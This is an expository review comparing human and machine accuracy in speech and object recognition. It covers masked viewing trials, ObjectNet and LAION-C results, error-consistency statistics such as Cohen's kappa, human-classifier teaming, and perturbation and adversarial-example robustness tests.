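People mostly outperformed speech recognisers in an experiment where knowledge of the language was less useful. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) compared how well volunteers and recognisers transcribed New Jersey licence plates from recordings damaged in the way digital radio damages speech. People did significantly better than Google's recogniser in every condition. A recogniser based on Whisper beat them only when the audio was compressed with one particular method and the bursts of damage were short. As the bursts grew longer, the difference between people and machines widened. Grammar and meaning can't help anyone guess the next character on a licence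 plate, which may be why recognisers' advantage with noisy sentences mostly disappeared. But the type of damage was also different, so the experiment doesn't prove this was the reason.

Human accuracy can depend more on who is listening than on the noise. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) concerns a Czech speaker who has impaired speech and breathes through an opening in the windpipe. The researchers trained a recogniser for this speaker's voice and compared it with people by character error rate, which counts errors in letters instead of words. Listeners who didn't know the speaker had a rate of 118%, so they understood practically nothing. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%, ranging from 42% to 90%. The best of them did significantly better than the recogniser. That assistant was used to listening without seeing the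 speaker's face and already knew roughly what the recordings were likely to contain.

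## Laboratory experiments with matched conditions

In the ImageNet comparisons, people could consult example photographs and spend several minutes on a difficult picture. Vision laboratories run more controlled comparisons. They show people and classifiers the same pictures, give both the same few answers to choose from, and usually limit how long people can look.

### The masked trial

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, used a trial that later studies have adapted. It takes 2.2 seconds.

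1. A small square appears in the middle of the screen for 300 milliseconds (ms). The participant looks at it, so that the picture will fall on the centre of the eye, where vision is sharpest.
2. The picture appears in the same place for 200 ms. This gives everybody a single look, with hardly any time to move their eyes to another part of the picture.
3. A mask, which is a patch of random noise, replaces the picture for 200 ms. Without it, the brain could go on working on a lingering impression of the picture.
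4. Icons for 16 categories appear for 1.5 seconds, and the participant clicks on one. The categories are everyday ones, such as knife, bear and boat, so nobody has to learn them. Participants must guess if they are unsure, so cautious people don't lose points by declining to answer. Guessing alone gets one picture in 16 right, or 6.25%.
5. The classifier receives the same picture, and the researchers reduce its output to the same 16 categories.

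The last step requires a calculation, because a classifier trained on ImageNet returns a probability for each of 1,000 categories. In a more recent experiment, *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) averaged the probabilities of all the ImageNet categories that belong to each everyday category. Adding them up would have favoured "dog", which covers many breeds, over "chair". Other researchers retrain the classifier's final layer to produce only the categories in the experiment, which also trains the classifier for the task.

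The viewing time was kept short to limit the brain's use of feedback, which the classifiers lacked. Geirhos and colleagues tested feed-forward networks, in which information passes through the layers once, from the pixels to the answer. The brain also has many connections that carry information back to earlier stages. But people can recognise an object in an ordinary picture in under 200 ms, and many researchers infer from this speed that the first stage of human recognition is mostly feed-forward too. If the mask cuts off the slower feedback, people and networks are doing roughly the same kind of processing.

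That inference rests on timing alone. Geirhos and colleagues claim only that the mask reduces feedback as far as psychological methods can.

### Distorted pictures in 2017

Geirhos and colleagues tested how well people and three networks, including GoogLeNet, the contest winner of 2014, recognised pictures that had been made harder to see. Removing the colour lowered the networks' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on average and people's by 1.9. Reducing the contrast lowered accuracy more for two of the networks than for people. The third, VGG-16, did better, and still got 17.5% right at 1% contrast, where people were only guessing.

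Random noise made the largest difference.

| Accuracy | No noise | Light noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

VGG-16 was nine percentage points more accurate than people on clean pictures but 31 points less accurate with light noise. In heavy noise, GoogLeNet and AlexNet classified nearly every picture as a bottle, while people's guesses stayed spread over the 16 categories. Only five people took part in the noise experiment, one of them a member of the research team. That is too few to establish a small difference in accuracy, but the difference here was large.

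### Distorted pictures in 2025

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer classifiers handle noise and blur much better. Li and colleagues argue that this doesn't necessarily mean classifiers have become better at handling unfamiliar pictures. Many are now trained on enormous collections of web pictures, such as LAION, that already include noisy and blurred ones, so noise is no longer a distribution shift for them.

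Li and colleagues therefore invented six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web:

- "Mosaic" rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each of them another photograph of a similar colour.
- "Vertical lines" redraws it in short, slightly bent strokes.
- "Glitched" shifts blocks of the picture sideways and separates its colours.
- "Luminance checkerboard" brightens and darkens alternate squares.
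- "Geometric shapes" covers it with circles, stars and squares.
- "Stickers" covers it with scraps of other photographs.

Each distortion has five strengths. Nineteen students each classified 600 pictures into 16 categories, under controlled lighting and with a bonus for high scores. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, with no mask mentioned, so the experiment did not test recognition from brief glimpses. They then had two seconds to answer. The students practised on other distortions, so the six in the test were new to them as well.

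| Accuracy | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. The overall scores support this, and the comparison, if anything, favored people. The best human score, 55.2%, averages the top scores on each distortion, which came from different people because each student saw only two of the six distortions. The 67.5% score came from a single model, a version of a classifier called EVA. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, between the average and best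 human scores.

The models' lead comes almost entirely from three distortions: geometric shapes, stickers and the luminance checkerboard. On mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, the best person and the best model were within five points of each other. Geometric shapes and stickers hide most of the object, over 90% of it at full strength, and Li and colleagues suspect that models often worked out the answer from the visible background. The 35-point lead on the luminance checkerboard is harder to explain this way because the checkerboard hides nothing.

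When Li and colleagues trained one model on the six distortions, its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, so the low scores don't mean that the distortions destroyed the information in the pictures. People might also improve with practice, but the experiment didn't test this.

### ObjectNet

ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues published in 2019, tests a more ordinary distribution shift than mosaic-like images do. It consists of 50,000 photographs of household objects in real settings, taken from varied angles and against varied backgrounds. A plate may be lying on a bed, for example, so a classifier that has learned to associate plates with tables gets no help from the background.

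ObjectNet has 313 categories and shares 113 of them with ImageNet. Convolutional networks that correctly named about 70% of ImageNet photographs named only about 30% of ObjectNet photographs in the shared categories, according to *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026), a study from the University of Plymouth. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) notes that ObjectNet's licence forbids tuning models on the dataset. If developers obey the licence, the photographs remain unfamiliar to classifiers.

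Some of the drop comes from the difficulty of finding the object. ImageNet photographs often show one object on its own, while ObjectNet photographs tend to contain several, and the classifier isn't told which one to identify. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) found that classifiers did about 20 to 30% better when given only the part of the photograph that showed the object. A gap of at least 15% between ObjectNet and ImageNet still remained.

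### The Plymouth experiments

The Plymouth researchers used ObjectNet to compare people with six models. Three were convolutional networks (VGG19, ResNet152 and InceptionV3). Two were vision transformers, a newer design that relates all parts of a picture to one another. The last was CoCa, which was trained on pictures paired with text. The study appeared in January 2026, but CoCa dates from 2022, so the results can't show how current models would do.

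In the first experiment, 25 people judged 600 photographs in ten categories. The researchers had picked the categories by how well the convolutional networks did on them. Three were easy (drill, plunger, safety pin), four were moderate (TV, doormat, helmet, mug) and three were hard (plate, vase, basket). Each photograph appeared twice, once for 50 ms and once for 200 ms, followed by a mask. The researchers retrained the final layer of five models on ImageNet photographs of the same categories. CoCa needed no retraining, because it can compare a picture with written category names.

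People got 86% right at 50 ms and 92% at 200 ms. CoCa scored about 92%, and the two transformers about 90% and 87%. The researchers assessed these differences with Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if a difference is real than if there is none. For people at 200 ms and CoCa, the factor was 0.20, so the data were five times more probable if the two were equally accurate. CoCa was more accurate than people at 50 ms, but the factor was only 3, which is weak evidence of a real difference. The researchers report in their results that people were more accurate than all three convolutional networks even at 50 ms, and the Bayes factors support this, but they contradict it in their discussion by describing two of the three as comparable to people.

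These averages depend on the choice of categories, much as the ImageNet scores depended on the number of dogs. Transformers and CoCa generally matched or beat people on the easy and moderate categories. People were far ahead on plates, vases and baskets, except that CoCa did better on baskets.

The second experiment removed the short list of answers. People typed one word for the object that stood out, and the models chose among all 1,000 ImageNet names without retraining. Half of the pictures were whole photographs and half were cropped to the object. One group of 25 people saw each picture for 50 ms, and another group of 25 looked for as long as they liked. A third experiment used a list again, with nine categories, and tested 398 people online at 50 ms.

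| Accuracy | People, 50 ms | People, longer | CoCa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten options, whole photographs | 86% | 92% (200 ms) | 92% |
| Free naming, whole photographs | 71% | 94% (no limit) | 70% |
| Free naming, cropped photographs | 83% | 96% (no limit) | 75% |
| Nine options, whole photographs | 86% | not tested | 92% |

CoCa's accuracy on whole photographs fell by 22 points when it had to choose among 1,000 names instead of ten. The accuracy of people given 50 ms to look fell by 15 points when they had to answer in their own words. The researchers take this difference as a sign that human vision is more flexible.

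However, the free-naming task favoured people in several ways. The researchers kept only photographs that all eight volunteers in an earlier test had named correctly. They also fixed spelling mistakes, accepted synonyms such as "television" for "TV", and gave credit for "vase and flowers" when the answer was "vase". CoCa had one guess from a long list, with no such allowances. These advantages probably explain part of the 24-point lead that people had with unlimited time, but they can't explain why people at 50 ms did so much worse on the same photographs.

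Cropping the photographs helped both people and machines. With whole scenes, people at 50 ms lost 12 points, CoCa lost five, and people with unlimited time lost two. The researchers write that whole scenes hurt people less than machines, but compared with CoCa, this is true only of people with unlimited time. People who saw a whole scene briefly often called a helmet a ball, a bowl or a mug. About 44% of the whole photographs showed the object somewhere unusual, so a quick guess based on the surroundings would often have been wrong.

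The 398 people in the third experiment scored 86% on average, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points. CoCa and one of the transformers scored clearly above that average, but CoCa's lead was less than half a standard deviation, so many of the participants probably did better than CoCa.

The researchers also compared each person's accuracy between every pair of the nine categories, and counted two categories as equally difficult unless the scores differed by more than 30 points. By this rule, 65% of people found all nine equally difficult. CoCa was the only model with the same pattern, which the researchers interpret as a sign that it categorises objects more as people do. This is weak evidence, because anyone who scores at least 70% in every category must have that pattern, as no two of their scores can differ by more than 30 points. CoCa may have matched the typical person only because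 both were accurate. The pattern was also not a fixed trait of each person, since 40% of people had a different one when they repeated the test after a short break.

### What a glimpse leaves out

One objection to the masked trial is that a score from a 50 or 200 ms glimpse understates what people can do, because in daily life they can normally look for as long as they need.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, showed 24 people computer-generated objects that were either upright or rotated into odd positions. Half saw each object for 40 ms and half for 150 ms, followed by a mask, and all chose between two names for it. Everyone then repeated the test without a time limit and got 98.9% of the rotated objects right, taking only two seconds on average. With the time limit, their accuracy on rotated objects fell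 towards that of the five image classifiers, the best of which scored 70.1%. The time limit reduced accuracy on upright objects much less.

Two details make the effect of time look larger than it was. In the test without a time limit, the two names were on the screen with the picture, while in the brief test they came afterwards. People taking the test without a time limit had also already seen every picture once. Ollikka and colleagues expected this earlier viewing to matter little because the task was so easy without a time limit.

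The choice of pictures also worked against the classifiers. Nearly half of the rotated objects were chosen because another classifier, EfficientNet, had got them wrong, and its mistaken answer was used as the wrong option. On the rotated objects that EfficientNet had recognised, the best of the five classifiers scored 82%, while people scored nearly 100%. But Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, scored 97.7% on all the rotated objects, so not all machines have difficulty with odd angles. People under time pressure made different mistakes from the classifiers, so they weren't simply seeing as classifiers do.

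David Mayo and colleagues at MIT measured a picture's difficulty by its minimum viewing time, which is how long people need to see it before they can identify the object. MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* (2023) describes how the team showed people photographs from ImageNet and ObjectNet for between 17 ms and 10 seconds and asked them to choose among 50 objects. After more than 200,000 trials, the team found that both collections consist mostly of photographs that people recognise quickly. Larger models had improved a good deal on these photographs but less on those that people needed longer to recognise. A classifier's average score can therefore rise while it makes little progress on the harder pictures.

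A slow photograph is by definition one that people eventually get right. A comparison limited to slow photographs therefore favors people, because it excludes photographs that baffle people but not classifiers. Even so, Simon Kornblith, an Anthropic researcher who wasn't involved, commented that the best systems of the time were only a bit worse than people on these photographs.

The time limit in a masked trial handicaps only people, so a human win is strong evidence and a machine win is weaker evidence. In the 2017 noise experiment, people beat the networks after seeing each image for 200 ms, and they would be unlikely to have done worse with more time. CoCa led people at 50 ms, but that lead had vanished at 200 ms. This objection to machine wins doesn't apply to LAION-C, where people had 2.5 seconds and the best models still won.

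### Other conditions that are hard to match

van Dyck and Gruber (2020), in *Seeing eye-to-eye?*, tried to match training instead of viewing time. They gave 65 people and three convolutional networks the same 15 photographs of each of seven kinds of ape, monkey and lemur, then tested both on new ones. On ordinary photographs, the median person got 18 of 21 right and the best network got 17. When the researchers tinted the photographs red, green or blue, people still got 81% right, while the networks got between 24% and 52%.

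But the 15 photographs covered only the last stage of learning. The networks had already trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs, and most of the people had presumably seen a gorilla before. The result is good evidence that those networks depended too much on colour, but it doesn't show whether people or networks learn faster from 15 examples.

Sometimes researchers can't give people and classifiers the same task. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, drew lines across photographs of 80 objects. The lines were black or matched a colour in the object or its background. People saw an object with lines across it for 150 ms, then one without lines, and judged whether the two were of the same kind. The classifiers chose from 1,000 names. Comparing the two accuracies would be meaningless, because a guess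 would be right half the time in the first task and almost never in the second.

People and networks can still be compared on which line colour lowered their accuracy most. People did slightly worse with background-coloured lines (85.5%) than with black ones (87.4%), while the older convolutional networks did worst with black. The difference for people is small and comes from only 80 objects.

### A result that reverses when the test changes

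Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, tested people and a classifier on telling closed shapes from open ones. Each picture showed a line made of three to nine straight segments, surrounded by shorter stray lines. The main line formed a closed shape in half of the pictures and stayed open in the other half. People picked out the closed shape 88.4% of the time. ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on pictures of the same kind, was right 99.95% of the time. Judging by these scores alone, the network was better at the task than people.

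Funke and colleagues then gave the network 15 variations without further training. It did well on several of them, such as shapes with more sides, moderately sized curved shapes and pictures with no stray lines. But when they changed the thickness or colour of the lines, its accuracy fell to or near chance. People scored 90.5% with white lines, slightly better than with black ones. Funke and colleagues assumed that people would also cope with the other variations. This is plausible, since a thicker line is no harder to follow, but it is weaker evidence than measured accuracy.

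They also tested whether the task required following the line by training a second network that used only patches 33 pixels wide and never processed the whole shape at once. It still got close to 90% right. The stray lines all had segments at least 32 pixels long, while the main line could have shorter ones, so a short segment with a loose end indicated an open shape, a clue nobody had noticed when designing the pictures.

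ResNet-50 seems to have relied on something else, though what that was remains unknown. When Funke and colleagues changed the stray lines in a way that hid the clue, the patch network failed but ResNet-50 still did well. Citing Firestone, they add that the failures don't prove that the network had no concept of closed shapes. One way to find out would be to train it on lines of many colours and widths, then test it on new ones.

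## Which inputs each side gets wrong

If a person and a classifier each get 900 of 1,000 photographs right, their accuracy is the same whether they fail on the same 100 photographs or on 200 different ones. In the first case neither can correct the other, but in the second at least one of them is right about every photograph. The overlap is also a clue to how they recognise things, because observers who rely on the same features should find the same pictures hard.

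### Error consistency

Error consistency is the extent to which two observers err on the same inputs, beyond the overlap expected by chance given their accuracies. The ImageNet contest organisers' experiment is a convenient example because annotator A1 and GoogLeNet labelled the same 1,500 photographs.

| | GoogLeNet right | GoogLeNet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A1 right | 1,352 | 72 |
| A1 wrong | 46 | 30 |

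The two had the same result, both right or both wrong, on 1,382 photographs, or 92.1%. That sounds high, but any two accurate observers agree on most photographs. A1 was right on 94.9% and GoogLeNet on 93.2%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been right on about 88.5% of photographs and both wrong on 0.3%, so they would have agreed on 88.8%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

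kappa = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp) = (0.9213 − 0.8882) / (1 − 0.8882) ≈ 0.30

where p_obs is the observed agreement and p_exp the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if the two observers always succeed and fail together, 0 if they agree no more than chance predicts, and negative if they agree less. Here, they disagreed on 118 photographs when chance predicts about 168, which is 30% fewer. They both failed on 30 photographs when chance predicts about five. Some photographs were evidently hard for both, but most of each side's errors were its own.

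Kappa counts shared successes as well as shared errors, so the name "error consistency" is slightly misleading. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann explain in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) that they chose the name because the few errors are the most informative trials. Shared successes are less informative because accurate observers agree on easy pictures however they recognise them.

### A paired test of accuracy

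The same table shows how the test based on disagreements, mentioned earlier, works. It is called McNemar's test, and it ignores the 1,382 photographs on which the two had the same result, because those photographs favour neither side. If A1 and GoogLeNet were equally accurate, each of the other 118 would be as likely to go to one as to the other, like a coin toss. In fact they split 72 to 46:

z = (72 − 46) / √(72 + 46) ≈ 2.39

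A1 would get a lead this large by chance about 0.8% of the time, or 1.1% by an exact coin-toss calculation.

Russakovsky and colleagues' figure of 2.2% also counts only leads in A1's favour, but it came from an unpaired test. An unpaired test treats the two observers' errors as unrelated, which in effect allows for 168 disagreements instead of the 118 that occurred. Putting 168 under the square root lowers z to 2.01, which raises the probability to 2.2%. The more errors two observers share, the more an unpaired test understates the evidence for a difference between them.

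### What limits kappa

Kappa corrects for accuracy but still depends on it. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that unequal accuracies limit how high it can go. If a person is right on 90% of a set of pictures and a classifier on 60%, kappa can't exceed 0.29, because even a classifier that fails on every picture the person gets wrong also fails on another 30% that the person gets right. If one of them is right every time, kappa is 0 whatever the other does. A low kappa between observers with very different accuracies is therefore little evidence about whether they recognise things in the same way. A1 and GoogLeNet had similar accuracies, and their maximum possible kappa is 0.84, so this limit doesn't explain their kappa of 0.30.

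Klein and colleagues prove that when two observers are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of answers one would have to copy from the other if it answered independently the rest of the time. "Copying" here means only being right or wrong on the same picture. When their accuracies differ, the share depends on which observer does the copying. The counts above would fit GoogLeNet copying 34% of A1's results, or A1 copying 26% of GoogLeNet's. The share no longer depends on who copies if the people in an experiment get exactly half of the pictures right, so the researchers recommend choosing pictures with that in mind.

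Kappa is also noisy, and most studies have published it without a confidence interval. Klein and colleagues calculate one by bootstrapping. They randomly redraw pictures from the original set, so some appear twice and others not at all, then recalculate kappa. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 pictures, which is roughly the size of the gap that earlier work had found between people and machines. They suggest at least 1,000 pictures per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, and no higher than 90%. The ImageNet experiment had enough photographs but too few errors, and a standard formula gives an interval of about 0.20 to 0.39 for its kappa.

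Kappa also doesn't record which wrong answer an observer gave, so a person who calls a blurred bear a dog and a classifier that calls it an oven count as agreeing. A low kappa may reflect either a different way of seeing or carelessness, since random slips fall on different pictures for each observer. The kappa between a person and a classifier therefore needs to be compared with the kappa between two people on the same pictures.

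### Whether errors are becoming more human

Much of the evidence comes from model-vs-human, a benchmark that Geirhos and others published in 2021. It has 17 sets of altered pictures, such as noisy photographs, sketches and silhouettes, which people classified in 200 ms masked trials like those described earlier. Klein and colleagues recalculated the results for 52 models with bootstrap intervals. People still agreed with one another more than any model agreed with people, but every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a ranking of models by how closely they resemble the brain, any of the top ten could have been second in error consistency. For that analysis, Klein and colleagues had to simulate the models' answers because nobody had stored them.

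Despite the overlap, the data support a distinction between the top and the bottom of the ranking, but small differences between neighbours are unreliable. When Klein and colleagues resampled the model-vs-human data, the new rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.88 with the original, so about 94% of model pairs kept their order. Because all the models were tested on the same pictures, comparing two of them picture by picture would be more precise than checking whether their separate intervals overlap, for the same reason that McNemar's test is more precise than an unpaired one.

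Part of the gap between people and models depends on how sharply each sees the pictures. Until recently, the highest kappa on this benchmark was 0.31, for Imagen, a Google image generator that researchers had adapted to classify pictures. Some researchers inferred that learning to generate pictures makes a model see more as people do. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) noticed that Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they gave shrunken pictures to OpenCLIP, which matches pictures to text and generates nothing, its kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.35. Blurring the pictures instead raised it to 0.37, about halfway between the previous record and the level of agreement between people.

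The likely explanation is that people don't take in much fine detail in 200 ms either. Blurring the model's input is the kind of adjustment Firestone recommends, since it limits the model as people were limited. Wolff and colleagues didn't retrain the model, so some of its unfamiliar errors had come from a sharper input than people had. They chose the blur strength by its results on the same benchmark, which makes 0.37 slightly optimistic.

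Li and colleagues report kappas between models and people of 0.15 to 0.45 on LAION-C, a set of six artificial distortions on which the best models beat the best people. (Their main text gives the range as 0 to 0.4.) Because older models had similar kappas on older tests, they conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human. Two things weaken that conclusion. Each picture had only one human answer, so agreement between people can't be measured for comparison. The best model was also about 20 points more accurate than the average person, which by itself would limit kappa to about 0.60 if all the pictures are pooled.

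The difficulty of the pictures also affects how closely models resemble people. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted the distortions in model-vs-human by how much they lowered people's accuracy. In the hardest group, people were only guessing, and their agreement with one another collapsed. Including such pictures makes a model look unlike people, even though people don't resemble each other on them either. In the two middle groups, models trained on pictures and text came closest to people, but no model agreed with people nearly as much as two people agreed with each other. The researchers also measured how often two observers who were both wrong gave the same wrong answer. By that measure, several models came close to people on moderately difficult pictures, so the models resembled people more in which wrong answers they gave than in which pictures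 they got wrong.

Results for the newest general-purpose models are less uniform. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes of objects and compared them with ten people's already public answers. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the average person. Of those, 30 had a lower kappa with people than people had with one another, and the other four had an equal or higher one.

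| | Accuracy on silhouettes | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 71.9% | 0.49 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.45 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.33 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model errs where people do. Across the paper's 45 models, accuracy and kappa had a weak positive correlation of 0.38, and the more accurate model had the lower kappa in only 37% of pairs. The paper's title suggests that models become less human as they become more accurate, which describes some comparisons well, such as SigLIP with CLIP or Claude Opus 4.7 with its predecessor, but not the models overall.

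Athreya and Malladi scored the four models against the average of ten observers but scored people against each other, which could have made the models' task easier. When they scored each person against the other nine instead, the human value barely changed, from 0.489 to 0.487, so the scoring difference doesn't explain the result. The small number of silhouettes is a bigger concern. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human value, so the data show that it errs about as people do, but not that it is more typical than a person. Scores for pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81.

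Models that make human-like errors on silhouettes may not do so on other tasks. In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) asked people and models whether pictures shown one after another matched in category, identity or position. Four large models that accept pictures and text scored close to or above people, but they reproduced the pattern of people's answers less well than most of the smaller networks the researchers trained on pictures for these tasks. The tasks depend on memory as well as recognition, so the result isn't directly comparable with the others.

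A classifier that keeps improving must eventually become less consistent with people, because kappa falls to zero as its accuracy approaches 100%. On silhouettes that people get right 72% of the time, a perfect model would have a kappa of 0 even if it recognised shapes exactly as people do and just made fewer mistakes. Researchers who want to know whether future models recognise images the way people do will therefore need pictures on which models and people have similar accuracies.

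### When a person and a classifier can correct each other

When two recognizers make different errors, combining their answers can improve accuracy if somebody can tell which answer to trust. A1 and GoogLeNet were both wrong on only 30 of the 1,500 ImageNet photographs, so a perfect judge choosing between their answers would have had an error rate of 2.0%, compared with A1's 5.1%. No such judge exists, and a practical rule for choosing achieves only part of that improvement.

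*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of combining a classifier's answers with a person's. The study used 10,000 small pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. Three sets of labels from online workers were each right on about 82% of the pictures, and 13 classifiers were right on between 84.5% and 90.0%. The combined method used the classifier's answer when its confidence was above a threshold and the person's answer otherwise. The table shows the results for a standard classifier that was right on 84.96% of pictures by itself.

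| Partner for the classifier | Partner alone | With a perfect judge | With the confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 81.88% | 95.82% | 90.05% |
| Majority of three people | 90.97% | 97.13% | 93.15% |
| Best second classifier for the column | – | 92.34% | 87.33% |

Adding a person who was less accurate than the classifier raised accuracy by 5.09 points, while adding the best second classifier raised it by 2.37. Judging by the published figures, the person helped more because their errors were almost unrelated to the classifier's, with a kappa of only about 0.10. The classifier's kappa with the second classifier in the perfect-judge column was about 0.56. That second classifier was right on 89.95% of pictures, but most of its errors were on pictures the first had also got wrong. Classifiers shared errors in this way even when Liu and colleagues trained them on labels from different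 people or used different network designs.

Besides unshared errors, the gain required that the classifier's confidence be a good sign of whether it was right, and that people do better than the classifier on the pictures it was unsure about. Both conditions held, because the classifiers' accuracy fell steeply as their confidence fell, while people's accuracy fell only a little. Without the first condition, the rule would replace right answers as often as wrong ones. The workers' answers were also independent, because they had labelled the pictures without seeing any classifier's output.

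The 5.09-point gain is less impressive than it looks, because the team's 90.05% accuracy is practically the same as the 89.95% of the best classifier working alone. An engineer could have got nearly the same improvement by switching classifiers, though adding a person to that best classifier still raised its accuracy by 2.71 points. The researchers also chose the threshold by its accuracy on the test pictures, which tends to overstate the gain. The result comes from one collection of tiny pictures, and some of the human labels were careless or hurried. With more careful workers, the team would probably be more accurate, but the person might then be the better choice for nearly every picture.

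### Errors a supervisor doesn't expect

How hard a picture looks to a person is only a partial guide to whether a classifier's answer needs checking. Liu and colleagues found that classifiers did worse on pictures that people took longer to label or disagreed about, but that people's accuracy was only weakly related to how confident the classifiers were. A supervisor who checks only the pictures that look difficult would therefore miss many of the classifier's failures, such as GoogLeNet's error on a picture of an ant on a flower stem.

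One can reasonably infer from these results that unfamiliar errors are harder to foresee, but none of the experiments asked supervisors to predict where a classifier would fail. Supervisors may learn a classifier's weaknesses with practice. Someone who knows that GoogLeNet has trouble with photo filters can check every filtered photograph, however clear it looks. Errors that people share with a classifier can be easy to foresee but hard to correct. A supervisor may know that two breeds of terrier are easy to confuse, check the photograph, and still choose the wrong breed.

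## Perturbation tests: small changes that alter the answer

Researchers use perturbation tests to check whether trivial changes to a photograph alter a classifier's answer, which ordinary test sets can't show. They give the classifier several versions of each photograph that differ only in ways irrelevant to the answer, such as a one-pixel shift, a slight tilt or a little noise.

### Average accuracy, flip rate and worst-case accuracy

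Suppose a test has N photographs and a researcher makes K versions of each. Three quantities summarise the results:

average accuracy = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σₖ [f(tₖ(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

flip rate under tₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ [f(tₖ(xᵢ)) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ minₖ [f(tₖ(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

where xᵢ is photograph i, yᵢ is its correct label, tₖ(xᵢ) is the photograph after perturbation k, and f gives the classifier's answer. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Average accuracy is the share of all versions that the classifier gets right. The flip rate is the share of photographs whose predicted category changes under one perturbation. Worst-case accuracy is the share of photographs that the classifier gets right in every version.

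Average accuracy doesn't determine how often a small change alters the answer. A classifier could be right on 95% of the original photographs and on 95% of copies shifted by one pixel, yet get different photographs wrong in each set.

| | It fails on the same photographs both times | It fails on different photographs each time |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 95% | 90% |
| Flip rate | 0% to 5% | 10% |

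The flip rate in the middle column can be above zero because the classifier may replace one wrong answer with another. With ten versions and 95% accuracy on each, worst-case accuracy can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. If errors are independent across versions, worst-case accuracy is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

The flip rate doesn't determine worst-case accuracy either. A program that answers "dog" to everything never flips and is nearly always wrong. But researchers can measure flips without reference labels, which is useful when the labels are unreliable. If each photograph has only one correct answer, a classifier that gives different answers to two versions of a photograph must be wrong on at least one. Its average error rate over the two versions is therefore at least half its flip rate.

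Worst-case accuracy means little unless the researcher names the set of perturbations, because adding more of them can lower it but never raise it.

### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network misclassify it. They found a change that was hard to see for every picture they tried. On ImageNet photographs, the changes averaged about 0.65% of the range from black to white. They could also choose the wrong answer, and made one network label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples.

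Random changes reduced accuracy far less than adversarial ones. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the classifier still identified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. A classifier can thus have high average accuracy under random changes of a given size even when the worst changes of that size reduce its accuracy to zero.

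Depending on the pair of models, between 2% and 87% of the digits altered to mislead one model also misled the other. Some even misled networks trained on entirely different examples, so these errors are not just accidents of one network's training.

### Shifts of a single pixel

Adversarial examples hardly ever arise by chance, but the slightest movement of a camera can shift an image by one pixel. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs using one-pixel shifts, which people can't see. When they cropped the photographs as developers do in training and moved the crop by one pixel, the top answer changed in about 5% to 14% of cases. When they shrank each photograph, placed it in a larger black frame and moved it by one pixel, the figure reached nearly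 30% for some networks.

Some of these flips may be harmless. When a photograph has more than one valid category, an answer can change from "desk" to "computer mouse" and still be right. But not all the flips were near-ties. The probability the networks gave their original top answer moved by 3 to 9 percentage points on average.

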